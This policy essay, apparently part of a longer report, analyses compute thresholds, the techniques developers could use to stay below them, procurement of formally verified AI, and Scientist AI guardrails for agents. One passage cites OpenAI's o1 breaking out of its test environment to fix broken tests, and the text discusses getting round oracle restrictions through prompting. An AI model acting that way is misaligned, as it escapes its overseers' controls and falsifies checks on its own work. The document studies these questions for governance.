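Compute thresholds favor narrow models, especially in Europe. The EU's presumption of systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations applies only to general-purpose models, so a weather model could exceed that threshold without taking on the systemic-risk duties. The US order covered any model above 10²⁶ operations, so the developer of a large enough weather model would have had to report it.

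The Commission's examples of exempt models also include one trained to play video games. Developers often train such models by reinforcement learning, the method that most worries Cohen and colleagues. A game-playing system can plan and act by itself, but it is exempt because it can't do much else. The exemption seems sensible for a game, but a model that controls industrial machinery without producing any language might be exempt for the same reason.

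The threshold favors small models that are turned into agents. The scaffold that makes a model an agent adds nothing to training compute, even if it keeps the model working on a problem for hours. Ansari argues that the capability of such systems lies in the scaffold as much as in the model. A company can also combine several small models. In *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, Harned gives the "Mixture of Agents" approach as an example of an architecture that may challenge compute-based rules.

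### Four ways to stay below a threshold

Pistillo and Villalobos examine four techniques that let a developer get more capability from less training compute. Developers use all of them for ordinary reasons, so using one isn't evidence that a developer is evading a compute threshold.

**Fine-tuning** means training a finished model further, usually on specialized data. A developer could stop just below a threshold, then continue training and call it fine-tuning. The US order didn't make clear whether the extra operations counted. The AI Act closes most of this gap because it counts fine-tuning and other work to improve a model before release.

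Counting every small adjustment would be impractical, since fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original compute and Hugging Face already hosted over 80,000 modified versions of Llama in late 2024. Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning compute only when it exceeds 15% of the original compute. They use a scaling law in which a model's prediction error is proportional to C^(−0.15), where C is compute. Reducing the error by 2%, the smallest change they consider statistically reliable, requires multiplying C by 0.98^(−1/0.15). This is an increase of about 14.4%, which they round up to 15%.

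The European Commission uses a higher figure when one company modifies another's model. The second company normally takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. A clever modification could stay well below both figures. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that one method drastically improved a language model's performance on some tasks with only 0.1% to 1% of the model's original compute.

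**Reusing a model** lets a developer avoid using compute to repeat the same learning. In distillation, a large "teacher" model produces examples from which a smaller "student" learns. Kickstarting and reincarnation use trained agents to speed up the training of new ones. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reuse can reduce training compute by up to a factor of ten. For instance, one kickstarted agent needed 9.58 times fewer steps to match an agent trained from scratch, and then outperformed it.

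A tenfold saving is probably too generous an estimate for language models. Some of the evidence concerns students that are ten times smaller than their teachers, but they may not perform as well. In the experiments that Pistillo and Villalobos plot for distilled language models, the best students needed 60% less compute to reach the same performance, a 2.5-fold saving. Even that would bring a model from 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to 8 × 10²⁴, below the EU's threshold.

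A developer could also train a teacher above the threshold, keep it private and sell only the student. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that any student of a covered teacher should be covered too. Alternatively, the threshold could be ten times lower for models made by reuse, which would be 10²⁴ FLOP in the EU. Oddly, this lower threshold would cover a weak student of a weak teacher but not a better model trained from scratch.

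**Model expansion** adds new, untrained parameters to a trained model. The larger model then learns faster than one trained from scratch, saving between 20% and 76% of the training compute in the experiments that Pistillo and Villalobos collect. Many of these experiments used small and fairly old models such as BERT and GPT-2 Medium, so it's unclear how much a developer would save at 10²⁵ FLOP. The EU's compute total would probably include training both the original model and the expanded one, but it wouldn't adjust for the saving.

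**More inference compute** lets a model produce a longer chain of reasoning or try a problem many times. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual inference compute can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. For math and coding, 100,000 to a million times more inference compute can replace a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in training compute.

Math and coding probably benefit so much because a computer can often check whether an answer is right. If a small model solves a problem on 1% of its attempts, the chance that it succeeds at least once in 500 attempts is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. A proof checker can then find the correct attempt, which somebody would otherwise have to pick out from hundreds of wrong answers. Compute thresholds therefore favor some verifiable designs by accident. They may also favor hacking agents, since a program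 can usually detect when it has broken into a computer.

Ansari illustrates the effect with a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training if the model answers in one pass, but only 10²⁴ if it uses more compute at inference. Pistillo and Villalobos use the same two figures. Both examples are illustrations rather than measurements of real models.

The extra computation needed at inference limits this method. By Pistillo and Villalobos's figures, a model trained efficiently with 10²⁴ FLOP needs about 10¹¹ operations to produce a token, and this number grows with the square root of training compute. A 10²⁶ model therefore needs about 10¹². If the smaller model uses 10¹⁴ to match it, the developer saves 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations in training but uses an extra 9.9 × 10¹³ on every token. The extra operations equal the saving after a trillion tokens, or a billion answers of a thousand tokens each. A popular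 chatbot would soon pass that point, but an agent that a company runs on a few valuable problems might never reach it, so the threshold mostly favors specialized or internal agents.

### Do developers deliberately stay below the line?

Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* argues that thresholds give AI companies another reason to use less compute, which they already want to do because compute costs money. By contrast, most banks still want to grow, even though they face stricter rules as they do.

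This argument is plausible, but it is based on incentives rather than on what developers have done. Pistillo and Villalobos likewise describe what developers could do. The incentive is likely to be strongest near the threshold. A company planning to use 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP might reduce its training compute to avoid the EU's duties, but one planning to use 10²⁷ FLOP would have to give up far too much.

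If developers were limiting compute to stay below the 10²⁵ threshold, a chart of models by training compute should show a cluster just below it and a gap just above. The cluster would be hard to see, because many companies don't publish their totals and outsiders' estimates can easily be wrong by more than the width of the gap. Planning documents would be better evidence, because developers allocate computing power well before a large training run. A regulator could ask whether a company had cut its planned compute after reading the law. Even then, it would be hard to tell whether a model used less compute because of the law or because of a better algorithm.

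### A cheap first filter

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker criticizes the basic assumption behind thresholds. According to Ansari's summary, she argues that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable and that more compute doesn't always mean more danger. Hooker also points out that many techniques greatly improve a model without adding to its training compute.

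Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept that training compute is an imperfect measure. *Training Compute Thresholds*, by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, argues that compute is still the most suitable measure for deciding which general-purpose models need a closer look. Developers can calculate it early, outsiders can verify it, and it correlates with capability. Testing for dangerous abilities would be more informative, but regulators can't test a model before it exists and would struggle to test every model.

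This is a fairly strong defense, because examining 20 models in depth is much more realistic than examining more than 200. Pistillo and Villalobos found around 20 models above 10²⁵ FLOP in December 2024, using a database kept by the research institute Epoch AI. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that Epoch had identified at least 201 models at the 10²³ level and another 126 that might have reached it.

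Hooker's criticism suggests that compute thresholds will miss more of the dangerous models as inference and scaffolds improve, which would make them less useful as filters. The AI Act partly addresses this by letting the Commission designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The criteria in the Act's Annex XIII include the model's level of autonomy and the tools it can use, so a small model built for agents could in principle face the same duties as a large one.

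The developer of a model above the compute threshold has to explain why it should be exempt, whereas the Commission has to notice a model below the threshold and make the case that it poses systemic risk. The Commission would also have to decide how to treat tools that customers add after release, since the same small model may be harmless in a translation app and dangerous in an agent with access to a company's servers. More detailed rules may not arrive soon. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal Commission note that put aside work on the systemic-risk criteria for the year.

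### The dispute over the EU's figure

The same note made a review of the compute threshold a priority for 2026. The threshold had already been debated for some time. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted to raise it to reduce the burden on their own companies. Bengio and other experts also supported revising it and giving developers a way to rebut the classification. The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation.

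In April 2026, it still hadn't committed to doing so, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). Tens of models were expected to cross the threshold in the following months. The EU amended the AI Act in July, but the duties for general-purpose models, including the largest, continued as planned, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

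Critics who call the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold outdated may mean that it no longer singles out the most advanced models. The compute used for those models has grown by four to five times a year, according to Ellis-Mohr and colleagues, so a model at 10²⁵ FLOP is now much further behind them than it was in 2023. If systemic risk means being among the most capable models, roughly as the AI Act defines it, the threshold should rise.

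But developers have also been getting better performance from the same amount of compute. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of two to six each year. Over two and a half years, that compounds to a factor of between about 6 and 88. A model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP in spring 2026 might therefore perform as well as one that would have taken between 6 × 10²⁵ and 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP in late 2023. If the concern is a fixed dangerous capability, such as being able to help somebody make a weapon, the threshold should fall over time.

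The countries asking for a higher figure read the Act more accurately, but it isn't obvious that the Act measures the right thing. A model doesn't become less dangerous because a competitor has built a better one. But if regulators lowered the threshold every year, it would eventually cover hundreds of developers and exclude few.

Ansari (2026) reports in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that Erben and colleagues recommend a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP with regular reviews. Llama 3 405B would fall below that threshold, as would any agent built on it. The reviews matter more than the number, because if the largest training runs keep growing fourfold each year, they will grow another tenfold in about 20 months and the EU will have to revisit the threshold. A higher threshold also leaves more room for agents built on small models to stay below it, so the Commission would need to rely more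 on designation.

### Counting everything behind an output

Aguirre's remedy is to count every operation that could have affected a given output of an AI system, including data preparation, training, fine-tuning and inference. For a distilled model, the total would include the teacher's training. If a student took 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and its teacher took 3 × 10²⁵, the student would count as 3.2 × 10²⁵. The count would stop where a person had significantly changed the input, and it would leave out discarded trial models.

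Companies would report these totals for models that exceed 10²⁵ FLOP in total or run at more than 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, very roughly the output of 1,000 H100 chips. Aguirre's top tier would set hard caps of 10²⁷ FLOP and 10²⁰ FLOP per second on the same two measures. In March 2025, no existing model's total compute had reached the 10²⁷ FLOP cap.

This would deal well with hidden teachers, but it wouldn't catch many small agents. The model in the earlier example, which needs 10¹⁴ operations per token, would run at 10¹⁶ FLOP per second if it produced 100 tokens a second, which is 1% of the reporting level. Aguirre accepts that a compute limit is imprecise and is unlikely to prevent dangerous human-level systems unless it is very low. He designed the caps mainly to stop superintelligence, and relies on his liability rules and risk tiers for other agents.

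At a much larger scale, the caps could favor chatbots. An agent's later actions depend on its earlier ones, so its total compute keeps growing until a person makes a significant change. An agent running at the maximum rate would use 10²⁷ FLOP in about 116 days. A chatbot could run at the same rate for years, because most of its conversations don't depend on one another. But an agent would need around 100,000 H100 chips to run at that rate, so the difference would affect few companies.

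Counting the teacher's compute would also burden some fairly harmless designs. A tiny model on a phone could have a higher compute total than a powerful chatbot if it had learned from a larger teacher. The developer would have to report it, and the rules could even prohibit it if the teacher was near the cap. A regulator could exempt student models that performed poorly in tests, but it would then be regulating capability as well as compute.

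### Can inspectors check the total?

Compute rules have so far depended on companies' own figures. Ansari found no independent technical system in the EU, the US or the UK for verifying that a company had disclosed all its training or reported the right amount of compute. Cloud providers' billing records are the easiest place to start, because they already show how many chips a customer used and for how long. But these records don't cover a company's own data centers, and a customer can divide its work among several providers.

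Software can also detect AI training from a computer cluster's behavior, such as its power use and network traffic. In one set of tests, it was 95% accurate across ten kinds of model. Researchers haven't systematically tested it against developers who disguise their training.

Meters inside the chips would be harder to evade. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that track operations, but Nvidia built them for debugging, and software can access them too easily for an inspector to trust them. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure meters, and another four years to get enough of them into use. Aguirre proposes starting with quarterly good-faith estimates and gradually moving to hardware-certified totals.

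Inference is harder to inspect than training because it happens in many more places. Ansari considers 20 ways to monitor or control it and finds that large providers already use the underlying technology for 15 of them. None would be adequate against a well-equipped government running its own models. Ansari's ratings don't cover people who run a small model on their own computers, where no provider keeps a record.

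A chip meter couldn't establish Aguirre's full total either, because it wouldn't show where the training data came from. Developers train models on internet text, some of which was written by other companies' chatbots. Under a strict reading of his rule, the compute used to train those chatbots would count too, but no inspector could trace it all. A more workable version would add only the training compute of models the developer knowingly used as teachers. Inspectors could look for those models in the developer's training code and its bills from other AI companies.

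## Can government purchasing create demand for verifiable systems?

Liability, licenses and compute thresholds mostly work by making some designs more expensive. A government can also buy the designs it wants. Verifiable systems are an obvious candidate because a buyer can check a proof without trusting the seller, although an agency can only buy guarantees that developers are able to prove.

### What developers can prove

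Ordinary code is the easiest thing to verify, including code written by a language model. Someone writes a specification in a formal language, and a proof checker confirms that the code meets it for every possible input. In the banking software example in *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026), one specification requires a new account to have a balance of zero. A program could meet that specification and still empty everyone else's account, so real software needs many specifications.

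A developer can also verify a wrapper, meaning software that limits what another program can do. An agent might propose any payment, while its wrapper rejects anything above $500. The developer only has to prove that the wrapper works and can leave the model unexamined. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) proves something similar about xv6, a small operating system kernel. An unverified program running in its sandbox can't change any files except those already open to it, but it can still print anything on the screen. A payment wrapper would have similar gaps, since it wouldn't stop a fraudulent payment of $400.

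Proving something about a neural network itself is harder. In many networks, each unit is either off and outputs zero, or on and outputs a weighted sum of its inputs. For any given combination of on and off units, the network is a simple linear formula. But each added unit can double the number of combinations, so 30 units can have about a billion. Checking programs can rule out many combinations at once, which makes the method practical for small networks such as simple controllers, but large language models are far bigger.

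The hardest thing to verify is how a general-purpose model affects the world. Whether a chatbot's advice harms someone depends on who they are and what they do with it, which can't be determined from the code.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to extend proofs to such effects. A developer would need a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier would then prove that the system meets the specification, or prove an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't, assuming the world model is right. For a delivery drone, the world model might describe the motors and the wind, and the specification might require the drone to stay ten meters away from people.

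Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from level 0, which means no world model, to level 5, where the guarantee holds in every possible world. A simulator that nobody can interpret is at level 1, and a model that human experts have fully audited is at level 3. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications similarly, up to one that captures everything people might want. Engineers routinely write specifications for automatic controllers, but "never give harmful advice" is much harder to formalize because people disagree about what counts as harm.

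The main objection is that a proof is only as reliable as its model of the world. If the drone's world model leaves out sudden gusts, the drone could hit people despite a valid proof. An assistant that talks to millions of users would need a model of those users. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anybody could make such a model both accurate and easy to interpret. They suggest that the model could instead allow for a range of human behavior, with a proof that covers the whole range. This makes the guarantee more credible, but few useful actions are safe against everything a person might do.

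Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose a developer proves that a plan is safe for n steps, and the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The plan is then safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.1%, this lower bound is about 99% for 10 steps but only 37% for 1,000, so the guarantee is weakest for agents that work on long tasks.

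They also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated dangerous plans would show that accurate world models are possible. This argument is less convincing, because a system might predict the world well without giving people a model they can inspect. Their best reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Testing, for example, relies on the assumption that conditions after release will match those in the test. No agency could buy a general-purpose assistant with this kind of guarantee today, but it could more realistically ask for proofs about the assistant's wrapper or the code the assistant writes.

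### Machine-written proofs in 2025 and 2026

*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) attributes the rarity of verified software to the cost of writing proofs by hand. Language models have started to reduce that cost. For *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues assembled 12,504 formal specifications and had off-the-shelf models write both the code and the proof, usually with five attempts per task. The models succeeded on 82% of tasks in the language Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Dafny and Verus automate much of the proof, while Lean leaves more of it to the model. Success on the easier task of verifying existing Dafny programs had risen from 68% to 96% in a year.

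Most of those tasks involved a single function. Ye and colleagues tested agents on 43 larger projects with 2,705 specifications in total. The best agent fully solved 27 projects, and no agent could solve 10 of them. Agents struggled most with properties that depend on many parts of a program, because they tried to prove each specification separately instead of building reusable results. Scores from different benchmarks aren't directly comparable, and *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) notes that researchers haven't settled on a standard benchmark for code.

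Experts working with agents can do much more. Kaashoek and Zeldovich used Claude Code to verify all 6,657 lines of the xv6 kernel in 102 days, including the time they spent building their method. The proof is about 1.6 million lines long, or 240 lines for each line of the kernel. The researchers still designed the overall approach, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper.

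They found 11 bugs in the kernel and one in the standard formal model of the RISC-V processor it runs on. The bug in the model is a small example of the main objection to guaranteed safe AI, which is that a proof about a system may not hold in practice if the model it relies on is wrong. Their proof doesn't show that the system will ever respond, or that one program can't leak data to another. An agency that handles secrets would probably want a proof about leaks first.

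Another project produced a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression library. According to the blog kirancodes, ten agents built it and proved it correct on their own. The theorem, presented in Lean (2026), is that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original. The program also passed zlib's ordinary tests, which matters because a program that left the data unchanged could satisfy the theorem too. Bowne and Spindler (2026), in *Formally Verified Code*, report that 105 million automated test runs later found two bugs, both outside the verified part.

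These results suggest that a government could already ask for proofs about small, critical pieces of software. But AI has also made unverified code cheaper. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026) describes a 100,000-line compiler that Anthropic's agents wrote in two weeks for under $20,000, and nobody has proved it correct. Vendors may therefore still find verification expensive compared with writing unverified code.

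### How a purchasing rule acts

An agency can refuse to buy any product that lacks a required property. This refusal gives vendors a strong incentive to add the property if several of them could meet the requirement. If none can, the agency has to waive the requirement or go without the product.

A scoring bonus is more flexible because the agency can still buy an unverified product if the proof is too expensive. Suppose a bidder loses one point for every $100,000 it charges and gains ten points for a proof. A verified product could then cost almost $1 million more than an equally good unverified one and still win.

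Under a guaranteed order, the government describes a system and promises to buy a set amount from a company that builds it. The company takes less risk because it knows it will have a customer. But officials have to describe the property they want proved years in advance, so they may end up paying for a proof of something that no longer matters.

Any of these rules may fail to change what a company sells to everyone else. Suppose a company's ordinary product earns 100. A verifiable version does less and costs more to build, so it would earn only 50 from private customers, plus 40 from a government order. That totals 90, so the company keeps the ordinary product. If it can make a separate government edition for 30, it will fill the order, gain 10, and leave its main product unchanged.

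A larger order wouldn't help. If the order were worth 100, the company would earn 150 by making its main product verifiable, but 170 by keeping the ordinary product and adding a government edition. Changing the main product would lose the company 50 in private earnings, while the separate edition would cost 30.

A company will make its main product verifiable only if the private earnings it would lose by doing so are smaller than both the value of the government order and the cost of making a separate edition.

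| Situation | Ordinary product only | Verifiable main product | Ordinary product plus government edition | Company's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of 40 | 100 | 90 | 110 | Separate edition |
| Order of 100 | 100 | 150 | 170 | Separate edition |
| Order of 40, no separate editions allowed | 100 | 90 | Not allowed | Ordinary product, no government sale |
| Order of 60, no separate editions allowed | 100 | 110 | Not allowed | Verifiable main product |
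| Order of 40, verifiable version earns 75 privately | 100 | 115 | 110 | Verifiable main product |

The government could refuse separate editions and buy only the version that the company sells to the public. This works if the order is large enough, but with an order of 40 the company would stop selling to the government.

It is usually better to reduce D. Cheaper proofs would do this, as would private customers who wanted proofs or a legal benefit such as Aguirre's safe harbor for provably safe systems. But cheaper proofs won't bring back customers who left because the verifiable product does less. For example, a payment agent with a strict spending limit may be easy to verify but useless to a company that makes large payments.

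### What US agencies ask for now

The main US purchasing rule that names a type of AI model concerns bias. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum known as M-26-04, instructs federal agencies to buy only large language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Vought sets federal purchasing policy as director of the Office of Management and Budget. Lawfare notes that the memorandum specifically targets language models.

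The rule covers every language model an agency buys, including one inside a larger product. Each agency decides whether to apply it to other kinds of AI model. Agencies don't have to apply it to national security systems or to models they get under a free open-source license.

The vendor has to provide an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model's training, risks and test results, guidance for users, and a way to report biased outputs. An agency can also ask for more, such as bias test results or a feature that makes the model cite its sources. The contract must let the agency end the purchase if the vendor refuses to correct a violation.

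Agencies therefore have to obtain documents and contract terms, but they don't have to ask for proofs. A vendor that added a verified wrapper to its language model would have to supply the same documents as one that hadn't. A program that answered questions from hand-written rules, without a language model, would avoid the mandatory terms. This accidentally favors older designs, though there is probably too little paperwork to change what anyone builds.

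Under the existing rule, an agency could go further and reward a proof when it compares bids. Vought already allows agencies to consider vendors' disclosures this way, as long as the request for bids lists this as a factor. He also tells agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data, such as model weights, where practicable. This protects trade secrets, but to check a proof about the network itself, an agency would need the weights or an outside laboratory that had them.

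Developers also can't be sure how long such rules will last. M-26-04 expires in December 2027 unless the Office of Management and Budget extends it. According to the Department of Energy (2026), in April 2025 two broader memoranda on using and buying AI replaced those of the previous administration. A company that needs three years to build a verified product might reasonably ignore a purchasing rule that could expire after two.

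### The Orange Book

The US military has already tried to create a market for verified software. In 1983, a computer security center within the National Security Agency published the Orange Book, a set of criteria for rating commercial products. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) describes its classes, which ran from D, for minimal protection, up to A1. For an A1 rating, a company had to verify formally that its product's design matched a mathematical model of security. Early drafts also had a class A2, which required a proof about the code itself, but the final version only discussed this as a future possibility.

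Officials expected companies to start with the modest class C2 and move up as the market grew, but few did. Lipner's table lists 76 evaluations between 1984 and 1998, of which 32 were for C2 and only 4 for A1. Some evaluations were of new versions of the same product.

Honeywell earned an A1 rating for its SCOMP system. Its marketing staff later estimated that A1 would enlarge the market by at most 5% compared with the class below, and the company gave up formal verification for the next version. Digital Equipment canceled its own high-security system in 1990 for lack of a market. Lipner, the manager responsible, knows the commercial reasons well but also has a reason to defend the decision.

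A weaker requirement had more effect. In 1987, a government committee adopted a policy requiring agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems. Companies then had their standard operating systems evaluated at C2, and agencies soon found it hard to buy a commercial system that hadn't been evaluated. C2 required features such as user access controls, which many private customers could also use. In the example's terms, D was small enough for companies to change their main products. Lipner isn't sure the policy caused the change, since companies might have added the features anyway.

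Lipner concludes that the government was too small a market to fundamentally change how companies built their products. This is a strong reason to doubt that public contracts will make AI companies adopt verifiable designs. But the Orange Book didn't test demand for proofs alone, because an A1 product also needed controls that labeled every file and user by security clearance. Commercial customers didn't want these labels and might have been more interested in a proof about a simpler product.

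Companies also couldn't predict their ratings. An early draft used IBM's RACF as an example of a C2 product, but in 1984 evaluators gave it the lower C1 rating. They also demanded design documents that some companies produced only to satisfy them. AI can make proofs cheaper than they were in the 1980s, but an AI purchasing rule could easily repeat the other mistakes.

### Credit for proofs in aviation

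Aviation regulators give companies a different incentive by accepting proofs in place of some tests. The 1992 standard for aircraft software set 66 objectives for the most critical programs. *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011) explains that a company could use formal methods if it persuaded the regulator to accept them.

A supplement called DO-333, published in December 2011, gave companies guidance on using formal methods to meet the objectives. The US regulator, the FAA, recognized it in *AC 20-115D* (2017). EASA's European guidance, *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, is closely aligned with the US circular. The trade publication Military Embedded Systems describes how developers can replace tests of individual program units with analysis in SPARK, a programming language with proof tools. It cites Airbus's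 and Dassault Aviation's experience combining formal verification with human review.

Suppose that testing a program costs 30, while a proof costs 20 and leaves only 5 of testing to do. If the regulator accepts the proof in place of the other tests, the company saves 5. D is then negative, so the company would use the proof in its main product even if no customer paid extra for it. If the regulator still requires all the tests, the proof adds 20 to the company's costs.

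Even so, companies have been slow to respond. Military Embedded Systems describes only a few pioneers since the 1990s. NASA's *DO-333 Case Studies* described the supplement as welcome but predicted that companies would need more guidance, so NASA commissioned examples from Boeing and Rockwell Collins in 2012. In 2020, FAS's *Formal Methods Objectives for Executable Object Code* was still explaining how to claim credit for a proof about the compiled program, which is what runs on the aircraft.

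An agency buying AI could offer similar credit. If a vendor proved that an agent's wrapper could never write to tax records, the agency could skip most tests of whether the model might alter them. It would still have to test whether the agent read the records correctly. But this approach works in aviation because companies already have to do expensive testing. The documents that M-26-04 requires are cheap to produce, so excusing a vendor from them would save it very little. An agency would have to require serious testing before it could reward proofs with an exemption from it.

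## Can a rule still tell designs apart once they are combined?

An agent with a verified wrapper is partly agentic and partly verifiable, so a court, licensing body or purchasing officer has to decide which part determines its legal class. The same problem arises when a customer turns a chatbot into an agent by adding software, which is often cheap to do.

### From answers to actions

Suppose a clinic has a language model that only answers questions, and it wants to keep at least 200 boxes of gloves in stock. A programmer could turn the model into a purchasing agent with a short program:

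1. The program sends the model the goal, the current stock and a list of permitted actions, and asks what to do next.
2. The model answers that the clinic should order 300 boxes from supplier B.
3. The program places the order on the supplier's website.
4. The website replies that supplier B has no gloves until Friday. The program adds this to its record and asks the model again.
5. The model suggests supplier C, and the cycle repeats until the model answers that the job is done.

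Let M be the model, g the goal and hₜ the record up to step t. The model's answer is aₜ = M(g, hₜ). The program carries out aₜ, gets a result oₜ, and adds both to the record to make hₜ₊₁. M is the same function throughout. It needs no memory of its own, because the program sends it the whole record each time.

Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* quotes a similar comparison by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky says that a tool and an agent both calculate which action would be best, but the tool reports it to a person while the agent executes it. He found this reassuring because programmers could choose the tool version of nearly any software. But a customer can choose the agent version just as easily, which makes the comparison less reassuring for a regulator.

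Aguirre concedes that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. He suggests that developers could train "myopic" models that have little ability to plan, or build "oracles" that avoid questions about what to do. Both restrictions seem fairly easy to get around. The glove program prompts the model for one step at a time, so even a model that plans poorly could run it, though such a model would struggle with jobs that need more foresight. If an oracle won't answer questions about what the clinic should do, the program can prompt it for what an experienced purchasing manager would probably do. An oracle that refused this question too would have to refuse many requests for ordinary advice.

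A rule that favors non-agents can lose its effect if customers can easily turn them into agents. In the first section's example, a strong tilt left the agent worth 30 to its developer and the non-agent worth 36. Suppose customers would pay 70 for the non-agent, which answers questions, but 85 for a version they can turn into an agent themselves. If the developer's costs don't change, the convertible version is worth 51, so the developer sells that one. Customers still end up with agents, but thousands of clinics and shops build them instead of one AI company.

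### Do markets turn tools into agents?

Gwern argues that there will always be economic pressure toward agents, because people usually want a job done and advice is only a step toward that. Human review also limits speed. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading firm's decisions, even infinitely fast software can only double the firm's speed. Reviewers may eventually make the results worse, too. Gwern reports that by around 2007, in chess games between teams of people and programs, the human partners' mistakes had become a weakness that opponents could exploit.

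Gwern also expects agents to be more intelligent. A system that can choose which data to study, how long to work on a problem and when to look something up should learn more from the same resources. Gwern gives a short proof that an agent can always match a tool, since an agent can choose to just answer. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act. Many people who worry about agents doubt that an agent would learn this reliably.

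There are good replies to the argument about intelligence. Choosing which examples to study is very different from ordering gloves, so a law could restrict one without the other. Large models also seem to get most of their ability from predicting fixed collections of text, so the strongest systems may be large predictors with a thin layer of agent software on top. The economic argument is harder to answer, but agents don't need unlimited freedom to be profitable. Trading firms already combine a lot of autonomy with a narrow set of permitted actions. Gwern also accepts that regulation may slow or stop the adoption of agents.

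If a system's agency comes entirely from the thin layer of software around the predictor, a law can regulate that layer and leave the predictor alone. But some of the agency may come from the predictor itself. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, argues that AIs tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. It cites a case in which OpenAI's o1 model broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. Removing the software around such a model would take away most of its power to act, but perhaps not its tendency to pursue goals.

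### Scientist AI

Scientist AI is an attempt to build a predictor without that tendency. In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues give the work of explaining the world and the work of answering questions to separate parts. A world model generates theories that might explain a set of observations, and gives each theory a probability. An inference machine then combines the theories to estimate the probability of an answer Y in a context X:

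P(Y | X) = Σ P(theory) × P(Y | X, theory)

Suppose a pump has failed, and the world model gives an 80% probability to a worn seal and 20% to a faulty power supply. If the chance of another failure this week is 10% with a worn seal and 60% with a faulty power supply, the overall chance is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6, or 20%.

Ordinary language models learn to imitate text, including text by people who are lying or want something. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes labeling most training text as claims instead. The system would learn from a sentence such as "this drug is safe" only that somebody wrote it. The drug's actual safety would be a separate, unknown fact that might help explain why they wrote it. A user could then ask whether the drug is safe, rather than what people tend to say about it.

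The two papers give several reasons to expect that such a system would have no goals of its own. Developers would train it on fixed data and never reward it for what happens after somebody reads its answers. They also couldn't choose between two versions based on which did better after release. Each question would have one correct probability, given the data, so the system couldn't choose an answer for its effects. It would keep no memory between questions. Training would also favor simple theories, and a theory with a hidden agenda would take extra information to describe. Each extra bit halves a theory's initial probability, so ten extra bits reduce it about a thousandfold.

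The 2026 paper also derives a limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

Suppose the possible predictors are grouped by how well they do on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training begins, and C is the most that training could multiply such a share. With invented values of one in a million for R and 100 for C, the probability would be at most one in 10,000. Bengio and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that R is tiny, because the harms they consider would require many coordinated errors, and that C is small, because training never directly rewards those errors. The argument about C seems weaker, because training might reward some feature that happens to accompany danger. The process for labeling the training text exists only as a set of requirements so far.

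Bengio and colleagues want to use Scientist AI as a guardrail on agents as well as for research. In the 2025 version, the guardrail considers the plausible interpretations of a safety rule, estimates the probability that an action would violate at least one of them, and blocks the action if the probability is too high. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes deploying a software patch. The guardrail in the 2026 paper compares acting with not acting. If p is the probability of harm with the patch and q the probability without it, the guardrail blocks the patch when:

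ln(p / (1 − p)) − ln(q / (1 − q)) > α

If p is 2% and q is 1%, the left side is about 0.70. A threshold α of 0.5 would block the patch, while a threshold of 1 would allow it. The left side would be almost the same if the probabilities were 0.002% and 0.001%, so the right threshold depends on how common and how serious the harm is. A regulator might reasonably want a say in setting the threshold.

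The guardrail only makes predictions, but the combined product can change the software on someone's servers. The safety argument in the 2026 paper covers only the predictor, not agents built on it or people who misuse it. A law should therefore class the whole product as an agent and require the developer to show that the guardrail is an effective safeguard.

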